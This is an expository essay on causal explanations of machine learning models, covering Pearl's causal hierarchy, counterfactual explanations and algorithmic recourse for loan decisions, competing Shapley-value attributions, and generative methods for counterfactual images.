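# Causal explanations of machine learning models and what they are evidence for

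## What is a causal explanation of a model?

A causal explanation of a machine learning model describes how the model's output would change if something else were different. That something may be an input (such as an applicant's income), a concept the input expresses (such as the tone of a letter), or a part of the model itself. People want such explanations so they can tell an applicant why a bank turned her down, look for discrimination, and find and fix faults.

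A trained model is a function that turns inputs into outputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed. A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. We call the model whose behaviour needs explaining the *explained model*, to distinguish it from any causal model that researchers use to explain it.

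### Interventions and counterfactuals

Most work in this field takes its idea of a cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The basic object in Pearl's approach is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each computed by a specified equation from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write the equation for a variable V as v ← f(pa, u), where pa are the values of V's direct causes and u are the background factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors.

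The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level (0 to 3) times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat (1 if it is on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

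An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. The intervention do(Flame = 1) replaces the equation for the flame with the value 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because changes pass only from causes to effects.

A counterfactual describes how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if the flame had been low, this piece of meat would have been rare. To compute a counterfactual, an analyst infers the background conditions from what happened, makes the change, and solves the equations again with those conditions held fixed. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which are about how the past could have gone differently, from interventional questions, which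 are typically about the future effects of an action.

Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if someone acts) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this case). Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented population to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this example. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

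The drug looks excellent at the level of association, since 74% of those who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. It looks bad at the level of intervention, because 25% would survive if everybody were given it and 40% would if nobody were. The results differ because doctors had been choosing patients who were likely to live anyway. The counterfactual question is how many of the people who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. The answer is only about 2%, a figure that has to be calculated from the equations because no experiment can treat people who have already died.

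The chapter's main theorem generalises this point by showing that data from one level are almost never enough to answer a question at a higher level. But anyone who knows the equations can calculate the answer at all three levels. Researchers normally know the equations of a neural network, though they rarely know those of a disease or an economy.

### The world, the function and the computation

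A causal explanation of a model can describe the world that produced the data, how the model's output depends on its input, or the computation inside the model. An invented loan decision shows why the difference matters.

A woman loses her job, which makes her more likely to fall behind on a loan. She applies to several lenders, so her credit file shows five recent enquiries. The bank has no record of the job loss. Its model starts from 10 risk points and adds 10 for each enquiry, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 50. She scores 60, so it refuses her. Why did she end up as a bad risk with no loan?

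If the question is about the world, the answer is her job loss, which raised both her risk and the number of enquiries. Deleting the enquiries from her file would not improve her ability to repay.

If the question is about the model's function, the answer is the number of enquiries. With four enquiries, she would have scored 50 and received the loan. The job loss cannot be the answer to this question because the model has no input for it.

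Explaining the computation requires looking at how the network gets from 5 enquiries to a score of 60. It might have one internal unit that holds ten times the number of enquiries, to which the output layer adds 10. A second network might have two units, one holding twenty times the number of enquiries and the other ten times, with an output layer that subtracts the second unit from the first and adds 10. Both networks give her 60, and they agree on every other applicant too. But setting the subtracted unit to zero raises her score to 110, and the first network has no unit with this effect. The explanation "one unit was holding her risk score down" is therefore true only of the second network, and testing the two networks on different applicants can't show which is which.

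Karimi (2026), in *Position*, divides the questions slightly differently, into those about data, models and single decisions. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the causal model of the world, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Both schemes separate the world from the model, a distinction that *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes as crucial and easy to overlook.

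Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the distinction between the world and the model's inputs by giving each feature two variables, one for the person's true property and one for the value fed into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but if a clerk typed a 4 where the file has a 5, the output would change although nothing in the applicant's life had. On this view the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations among the real-world features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead includes those relations in the explanation, so that a root cause that works through other features also receives credit. The two proposals seem to answer different questions.

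In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define the difference precisely. A feature is irrelevant to a function f if some function g that never receives that feature gives the same output as f for every possible input. A feature is causally irrelevant to an outcome Y in the world if the distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x. In the loan example, credit enquiries are relevant to the function but causally irrelevant to the outcome.

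Can anyone infer the world's causes from the model's function? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when this is legitimate. Their standard example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales: raise the sales figure and the prediction rises, though ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that changing an input shifts the prediction, on average, exactly when that input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

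- the statistical dependences in the data match the true causal graph
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely
- no relevant variable is missing from the data
- none of the inputs is a consequence of the outcome

The bank's data violate the third condition because the job loss is missing and the enquiries act as a proxy for it. Real credit data will presumably violate it most of the time, so a claim about the world needs its own causal argument. Published papers often omit that argument. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from applied papers that no standard method of scoring features can support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

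There is also experimental evidence that a method suited to one question can do badly on the other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of scoring how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One breaks the statistical links between features before measuring an effect, while the other keeps them, so a feature can be given credit merely because it correlates with something the model uses. The researchers trained a model to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub. They then ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to the average value, starting with the highest-scoring. The model's predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the link-breaking scores.

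They then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the result reversed, and the link-keeping scores recovered more of the 40. The test was easy, since the simulated response was a plain sum of the genes' activity plus noise, and the result does not show that correlation implies causation. But it supports the paper's conclusion that the right score depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the process behind the data.

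Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a model and tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms people can follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a strong form of the field's outlook, that the reason for a prediction lies in the model's internal mechanisms. An applicant who only wants to know what to change on her form doesn't need to understand those mechanisms, but someone who needs to predict how the model will behave after an engineer edits or retrains it probably does, because the two loan networks above would respond differently to the same edit.

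### Perfect access, and what it leaves unsolved

A neural network is already a structural causal model. Karimi treats the layers and the output as the variables, and the particular input, together with any random settings, as the background conditions. The equations are in the program code. Anyone who holds the weights can read every activation, overwrite any of them, and rerun the model with exactly the same background conditions and nothing else changed. Experiments can therefore answer the kind of question they could not answer for the dead patients. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that nobody can measure or manipulate the weather, a brain or an economy with this precision. This advantage depends on access, and outsiders who study a company's closed model can usually vary only what they type into it.

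Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Position*, where they hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a raw activation, since the experimenter can change it and observe the result. The caution is more justified for a concept such as sentiment, which nobody can directly change on its own. If sentiment always shifts together with topic in the available examples, the experimenter cannot tell which of the two made the difference.

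Geiger and colleagues observe that, in an obvious sense, the low-level causal facts about a network are known from the start, since every output follows from the weights and the input by arithmetic. Yet a reader could not tell from a printout of that arithmetic whether the network had learned to add or had memorised a table of sums. Karimi argues that having the true causal model is sufficient to answer every question people ask of explainable AI. Researchers already have that model for the function and the computation, but they are still looking for explanations. Karimi himself concedes that tracking billions of low-level nodes does not scale to human comprehension.

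The difficulty is finding a simpler description that is still true. Weather forecasters can talk about pressure and fronts without mentioning molecules because these large-scale quantities reliably affect one another. Whether a network has such quantities, and what they are, has to be determined empirically. Causal abstraction is one precise account of when a simpler description is true. It requires that interventions on a simple algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network.

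The word "cause" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal models presuppose that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Other philosophers tie causation to mechanisms, meaning parts whose activities and organisation produce the effect. When an intervention changes a network's output, researchers have found something that makes a difference to that output, but they disagree about when they have also found part of the mechanism.

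### How much a result is worth

When a simple description of a network passes a test, the evidential value of that result is the probability of passing if the description is true, divided by the probability of passing if it is false. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds that the description is true by this ratio to get the odds after the test.

If 95% of true hypotheses and 90% of false ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A hypothesis that had a 20% chance of being true, or odds of one to four, now has a chance of about 21%. If only 5% of false hypotheses pass, the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the chance rises from 20% to about 83%. The difference comes entirely from the pass rate of false hypotheses, which researchers seldom report when they announce that an explanation has passed.

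By the same rule, failing the lenient test halves the odds (0.05/0.10), so failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.7, even if the tests are independent of one another given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, and tests on similar inputs rarely are.

The probability that a false explanation passes a test depends on which rival explanations are being considered. Joshi and colleagues discuss a language model that refuses harmful requests and has a layer whose activations accurately predict the refusals. We would expect this accuracy if the layer causes the refusals, but we would expect it equally if an earlier layer affects both the activations and the refusals by separate routes. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, and the accurate prediction is almost no evidence for one over the other. Overwriting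 the layer's activations and checking whether the refusals change is a much stronger test, because the second hypothesis predicts that they won't. If two hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment that anyone can run, the ratio is always exactly 1, and passing more tests doesn't change the odds between them.

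## Which inputs made the difference to a decision?

An invented lender uses two inputs, income and savings, both in thousands of dollars. Its model computes

score = 0.4 × income + 0.6 × savings

and the lender approves anyone who scores 32 or more. In the world, people save out of what they earn:

savings = 0.5 × income + noise

The noise covers everything else that affects savings, such as an inheritance or a vet's bill. Ana earns 40 and has savings of 15. Her score is 16 + 9 = 25, so the lender turns her down.

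Income's effect on Ana's score can be measured in two ways, both correct but easy to confuse. If a clerk raises the income on Ana's form by 10 and leaves the savings alone, her score rises by 4. If Ana finds a job that pays 10 more and keeps saving as before, her savings also rise by 5, and her score rises by 4 + 3 = 7. The 4 measures how the model's function responds to income when savings stay fixed, while the 7 measures what would happen to Ana's score if her income went up in the world.

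### The smallest change that would have worked

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. They argued that the European Union's data protection law gives no binding right to an explanation, but that companies could offer counterfactual ones without disclosing how their models work.

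To find the change, a program holds the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that is close to the real input x and produces the desired output y′:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and d penalises distance from the real case. The program solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

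d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features, and such answers are easier to explain.

If incomes are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the MADs are about 13.5 for income and 9.5 for savings. Ana needs 7 more points. She could get them from an income input 17.5 higher, at a distance of 1.30, or from a savings input 11.7 higher, at a distance of 1.22. The change in savings has the slightly shorter distance, so her explanation is that she would have received the loan if her savings had been 26.7.

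The choice of distance can greatly affect which changes a search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance and race limited to its two recorded values, the search returned impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. It also changed the race of the two Black students among the five examples to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

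Race may have affected a decision even if the explanation leaves it unchanged, as Wachter and colleagues warn. Ana's explanation likewise omits her income, although a higher income input would also have got her the loan. On the philosopher James Woodward's definition, one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. Savings meets this condition, so the explanation has identified a cause of the model's output. Income also meets it, and the explanation omits it only because the required change in income was slightly larger under the chosen distance measure.

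This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to contest a decision. Someone who suspects that a lender used her age needs a complete list of the inputs that made a difference, and a list of nearby alternatives may omit some of them. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which helps but still doesn't guarantee a complete list. Testing inputs one at a time can also miss some, because some inputs change a decision only in combination with others.

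### From explanation to advice

Wachter and colleagues define their explanations with all other variables held constant, knowingly ignoring causal links between features. One reason they give is that people can use the explanations to check their files for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry doesn't alter the others. The other is that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public. The first reason seems right. If the lender has recorded Ana's income wrongly, the 4 is the relevant number. But that reason doesn't help with their third aim, which was to show people what to change.

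Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make this objection in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation describes the feature values a person needs but not how to achieve them, and actions have side effects. Ignoring those effects can make advice needlessly demanding, as it does for Ana, or make it fail. In one of their examples, a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher site for a rice paddy, but higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that, in general, changing just the features on the list is guaranteed to work only if none of those features affects any other feature.

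They propose searching over actions instead of inputs:

A* = arg min over A of cost(A; x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the lender's decision, F is the set of equations that govern the world, and F_A is the same set after the person takes action A. F⁻¹ recovers the background conditions from the person's actual features. Further constraints rule out impossible actions, such as getting younger. For a pay rise of 10, the calculation for Ana has three steps:

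1. Infer the background. Her noise term is 15 − 0.5 × 40 = −5, so she has 5 less than people on her income usually have.
2. Make the change. Set income to 50 and leave the savings equation as it was.
3. Predict the result. Her savings become 25 − 5 = 20 and her score becomes 20 + 12 = 32, so the lender approves her.

If we measure only the change that Ana has to make herself, in the same MAD units as before, the pay rise is a change of 10/13.5 = 0.74 and the extra savings of 11.7 are a change of 1.22. The pay rise takes less effort, even though it leaves her further from where she started than the extra savings would, because both features change.

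The result also depends on the kind of intervention. The standard operation do(savings = 20) stops income from affecting savings, so Ana would still need a pay rise of 10 to reach 32. If her sister gives her 5 and she keeps saving, the gift adds to the savings equation without replacing it, and a pay rise of 5.7 is enough. Karimi and colleagues include both kinds of intervention. They also distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from those that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score.

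The researchers tested the method on German credit data, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Following advice from counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than following the method's advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Under the counterfactual advice, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, while under the method's advice he would have waited one year and asked for $800 less. The experiment could only measure the size of the reduction in effort, because the researchers had already proved that their best action never takes more effort than a feasible one derived from a counterfactual explanation. They also estimated the causal equations by linear regression, and did not follow any real applicants to see whether the advice worked.

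Those equations are the main practical difficulty. If people really save 30% of extra income rather than 50%, Ana's pay rise of 10 brings her only to 30.8 and the lender refuses her again. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph, meaning which features affect which, and finds actions that work with high probability. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that explanations and recommendations require different levels of causal knowledge. The lender can compute Ana's counterfactual explanation from its own model, but to advise her it has to know something about how people save.

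Even correct advice can mislead if it leaves out its conditions. If the lender tells Ana that an income of 50 will be enough, she may conclude that her savings no longer matter and spend 5 of them on a holiday. Her score would then be 20 + 9 = 29. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation should therefore name the variables that nobody may interfere with. He distinguishes three ways in which setting some variables X can be sufficient for an outcome Y:

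- Weak sufficiency: Y follows as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- Direct sufficiency: Y follows whatever values anyone gives to the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency along a network N: setting X settles every variable in N, including Y, whatever happens to the variables outside N.

Given Ana's shortfall of 5, an income of 50 is strongly sufficient for approval along the network of savings and decision. This means she would be approved if she earned 50 and let her savings grow as usual. Holding her savings at 15 instead would itself be an intervention, and would again leave her on 29.

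Beckers uses the same framework to define an actual cause, meaning an event that explains an outcome in a particular case. A value x, rather than x′, is an actual cause if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no redundant parts, and that explanation would need further conditions if x′ replaced x. Consider Ben, who earns 100 and has savings of 110. With no income he would still have savings of 60 and a score of 36, so no change in his income alone would lose him the loan. Yet an income of 100 secures approval even if he has no savings, because it contributes 40 points. An income of 70 contributes only 28, which is not enough without savings. Earning 100 rather than 70 is therefore an actual cause of his approval. Ben would want to know this if he were thinking of taking a job that pays 70 and spending his savings before he applies.

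The definition also rules out some bad advice. Suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work. But the absence of a fire would have been sufficient even without the sprinklers, so under this definition the fire did not cause the building's survival. Beckers proves that his three kinds of sufficiency coincide when no input affects another, so methods that assume independent inputs cannot distinguish them. He assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model of the world, which no lender has.

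### Dividing a score among the inputs

The average applicant has an income of 50, savings of 25 and a score of 35, so Ana is 10 points below average. Another way to explain her result is to work out how many of those points are due to her income and how many to her savings.

The most popular answer uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. The calculation starts with no features known, reveals Ana's features one at a time, and records how the expected score changes at each step. It then averages over every possible order. For feature i out of a set N of n features,

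φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The values always add up to the person's score minus the average score. Researchers disagree about v(S), because they have to decide what values to give the features that are still unknown. The three main proposals are:

- Observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S], an average over people who share the known values.
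- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], an average over everyone.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)], an average over what would happen if someone set the known features in the world.

When only Ana's savings are known, the observational expectation is 16 + 9 = 25, because under the distributions assumed above, people with savings of 15 earn 40 on average. Giving someone savings of 15 does not change what they earn, so the causal expectation uses the average income and is 20 + 9 = 29. The marginal expectation is also 29. When only her income is known, the observational and causal expectations are both 28, because people who earn 40 have savings of 20 on average. The marginal expectation leaves savings at 25 and is 31. Averaging over the two orders gives the first three rows of this table.

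| Version | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | −3.5 | −6.5 | How much does learning each value change the score we expect? |
| Marginal | −4 | −6 | How much does each input change the function's output? |
| Causal | −5.5 | −4.5 | How much does setting each feature in the world change the score, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric, income first | −7 | −3 | How much does income matter with its consequences, and what do savings add? |

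Ana's income is 10 below average, so the −4 and the −7 are the two numbers from the start of the example with their signs reversed.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version. They describe a function that simply returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, in a population where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the observational method credits each with 1/4, although the function ignores x₂. The marginal method gives x₂ nothing. SHAP, a widely used software package, took the observational expectation as its theoretical goal and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity all along, and that attempts to improve on it were mistaken. Since anyone can set an algorithm's inputs without altering the person they describe, they derive

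E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and for this reason other researchers often call marginal values "interventional".

*Causal Shapley Values* applies the same do-operator to the features in the world. Its example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season as an input. The marginal explanation for a 13-degree day is the same in autumn and in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The causal method also separates direct from indirect effects. Of Ana's −5.5 for income, −4 is direct and −1.5 comes through savings. The −1.5 is half of the full indirect effect of −3, because that effect appears only when income comes before savings, which happens in one of the two orders.

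Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the weights on the orders:

φᵢ = Σ over orders π of w(π) × [ v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before i) ]

In the version they use most, w is zero for any order that puts a known effect before its cause. This gives up symmetry, the rule that two features that always contribute equally must receive equal credit. They accept this because a user may prefer to credit only the cause when it completely determines another feature. The method works with partial knowledge, even a single known causal link. Putting effects first is also possible, and with observational expectations it would attribute all 10 of Ana's missing points to her savings.

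Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. To calculate asymmetric Shapley values, they put age, sex, native country and race before all the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for roughly 3% of the accuracy. Both calculations used the same network, so the difference comes from the assumed order and the correlations in the data. The method also uses observational expectations, which credit sex for any correlation with later features, whether or not sex causes it.

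*Causal Shapley Values* describes the same problem more generally. If two features share a hidden cause and neither affects the other, the asymmetric method still credits a feature that the model never uses. Adding a causal link of zero strength can also change the method's values. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. Each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the user declares that the first input comes before the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2.

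All of these methods have practical drawbacks. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), observational values require an additional model of how the features are related, and marginal values require running the explained model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. In the census data, for example, marginal averaging can produce a person listed as both a husband and never married. Causal values require causal knowledge. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user specifies a partial causal order and, for causal values, which groups of features are subject to hidden common causes.

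*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) agrees with Chen and colleagues that the choice depends on what the user wants to explain, and Ana's case supports this. An auditor who wants to know how the lender's formula uses her income needs the −4. Ana, wondering how much her low pay has hurt her, probably wants the −7. It is harder to think of someone who needs the −5.5, because it averages a scenario in which income changes first with one in which savings do. *Causal Shapley Values* defends the average by citing a psychological theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, but concedes that the better choice may depend on context.

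### Does an explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi argues in a 2026 position paper that disputes like this persist because researchers have neglected the ground truth that would settle them, which is the causal model of the relevant system. He supports this with two theorems about six questions, two each on data, models and decisions. He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches the true structural causal model's prediction. The first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The second is that it is necessary, meaning that any model with a different equation, or a different distribution of background factors, will get at least one question wrong.

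The first theorem adds little to the definition, because the equations of a causal model already fix the answers on all three of Pearl's levels, and Karimi defines the correct answers as the ones the true model gives. The second theorem follows almost entirely from a further assumption, that for any two different models at least one of the six questions has different answers. A wrong model must then differ from the true one on at least one question, and the true model's answer is correct by definition.

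The assumption is also doubtful as stated. If we rewrite the savings equation as 0.5 × income + 2 × noise and halve the standard deviation of the noise, the equation and the background distribution both change, but every prediction about income, savings and scores stays the same, including every counterfactual. The assumption holds only if we exclude such pairs of models or count the scale of an unobserved quantity as part of the answer.

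Karimi denies that the result is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which statisticians use as a benchmark even though they can rarely compute it. But we can define a predictor's error rate without mentioning that classifier, so we learn something when we prove that the classifier minimises it. Karimi's standard of correctness, by contrast, already refers to the causal model. A comparable theorem would be that only the true model achieves the best result on some independent measure of success, such as how often people who follow an explanation get their loans.

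The necessity claim also concerns all six questions together, and a single question can require much less. Anyone can find the 4 by running the lender's model twice. Finding the 7 requires knowing that people save half of any extra income, but not how the noise is distributed. Karimi argues in an appendix that nobody can work out how a model turns inputs into outputs without causal information, partly because hidden common causes distort the correlation between inputs and outputs. That is a problem only for someone who has to rely on records of past cases because they cannot run the model.

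Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal. He accepts that the true model is rarely available and that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do. It is still sensible to recommend stating the causal assumptions behind each explanation, including which system they describe. The Shapley dispute supports this recommendation, because both sides write do(X_S = x_S) but apply it to different systems.

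## How are realistic counterfactual inputs generated?

An analyst can test how a lender's model responds to income by changing one number in the input. Changing a concept in an image or a text is harder because no single input value represents it. A cow in a photograph is a pattern across thousands of pixels, and changing those pixels independently produces coloured speckle, not the same field without the cow. Deleting a politician's name from a news article leaves in place the topics and turns of phrase that came with it, and Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, expect that a classifier could probably still identify whom the article is about.

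Changing a concept means producing a new input that looks real and differs from the original only in that concept and its consequences. People can edit inputs by hand, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new images or texts like them. This adds a second model to the experiment, so if the explained model's output changes, it may be because that model uses the concept or because the generative model altered something else.

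### The causal concept effect

The causal concept effect is the average change in a model's output when someone changes a concept by intervention. For a model f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0),

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where X is the input and E is an average over inputs. The intervention takes place in the process that produces the input, such as the scene in front of a camera. Feder and colleagues credit the measure to Goyal, Shalit and Kim, who introduced it for images in 2019. There is also a version for a single input x, which compares the output for x with the expected output for the same input after the change.

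Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever a photograph shows grass and 0 otherwise. Farmers keep cows in fields, so 90% of photographs with cows show grass, compared with 20% of photographs without cows. The average output is therefore 0.9 with cows and 0.2 without, a difference of 0.7. But adding a cow to the scene or removing one, without changing the ground, never changes the output. If half of all photographs contain cows, then 55% show grass, and the average output is 0.55 under both do(cow = 1) and do(cow = 0), so the causal concept effect of cows, which is the difference between these two averages, is 0.

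The 0.7 comes from confounding. The type of scene affects both whether there is a cow and whether there is grass, much as natural resistance affected both who got the drug and who survived in the earlier medical example.

A generator trained on the same photographs can bring the confounding back. Suppose an analyst uses it to add cows to the photographs that have none, and 80% of these also have no grass. If the generator paints grass under the cow in a quarter of the grassless photographs, the classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 in 20% of all the edited photographs. The analyst then records an effect of 0.2 for cows, which the classifier ignores. The outputs all come from the explained model, but the analyst has misdescribed what changed in the photographs.

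### Letting the factors emerge from the data

One approach doesn't start with named concepts at all. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a generator that builds each image from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. They split the list into a part α, which should affect the classifier's output, and a part β, which covers everything else that varies between images. Training looks for the generator g that maximises

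I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

The first term is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output Y, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. The second measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the generator could produce images that strongly affect the classifier's output but never occur in practice.

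Mutual information normally measures association, but here it measures causal influence because the factors are independent of one another and nothing else in the model affects α. Observing a value of α is therefore equivalent to setting it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stress that this depends on their modelling decisions.

The two terms can conflict. The researchers describe a classifier that gives a high probability only when two conditions hold. With a small λ, both factors point in the same direction, the one that changes the output most. A larger λ makes them point in different directions, so that together they cover the data. To choose the settings, the researchers first fit the generator with only β factors, adding more until the fit stops improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ to preserve the fit, until the influence on the output levels off.

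With the trained generator, raising and lowering α across many images shows what the classifier responds to in general, and the value of α for one image helps explain that image's classification.

For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the procedure selected one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and changed the classification, while changing the β factors altered features such as stroke thickness and slant without affecting the classification. For a second network, which classified pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, there were two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value greatly reduced the network's accuracy, while doing the same to a β factor made almost no difference. The researchers also measured accuracy on images that the generator had reconstructed without changing any factors, which shows how much of the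 loss comes from reconstruction alone.

These results show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence about the classifiers. The method chooses α for its influence on the output, so we would expect a large influence. And any accurate classifier of 3s and 8s must respond to the strokes that distinguish them, so the explanation would probably look much the same for many classifiers. A harder test would use a classifier with a known flaw, such as relying on thickness, and check whether α captures it.

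The independence of the factors also makes explanations harder to interpret when concepts occur together in the data. Suppose the method is explaining the grass classifier and α alone controls the grass. Cows and grass tend to appear together in the photographs, and β is independent of α, so the generated images can reproduce this correlation only if α also affects cows. Increasing α then adds both grass and cows, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier looks for cows. The classifier's output does change, but viewers have to decide for themselves which visible change caused it.

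The method needs the classifier's probabilities and their gradients (how each probability responds to tiny changes in the input), which outsiders usually cannot get from a company's closed model. It does not need labels or a causal graph.

### Changing a named concept in an image

An auditor who wants to know about age or grey hair needs a generator that can change that concept on request. A deep structural causal model is a structural causal model in which neural networks serve as some or all of the equations, including the one that produces the image:

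x = g(z, w)

Here z contains the named concepts, which may affect one another, and w contains everything else in the picture, such as the pose and the background. To produce a counterfactual, a program follows the same three steps that gave Ana's score after a pay rise. Take a photograph of a young woman, and suppose that age affects hair colour:

1. Abduction: infer w from the photograph, along with the background terms that help determine her hair colour.
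2. Action: set her age to old.
3. Prediction: work out her new hair colour from her new age and the same background terms, then generate an image from the new concepts and the old w.

The explained model then classifies the new image. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems that learn to infer the background terms from an image. Dash and colleagues (2022) used a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Komanduri and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model.

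Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. If these steps add no further randomness, a program can run them backwards from a photograph to find the noise that would have produced it. It then changes the concept and runs the steps forwards again from the same noise. The noise serves as w, so the method assumes that it contains no information about the concept. If the noise does contain some information about the old concept, the new image will mix the old concept with the new one.

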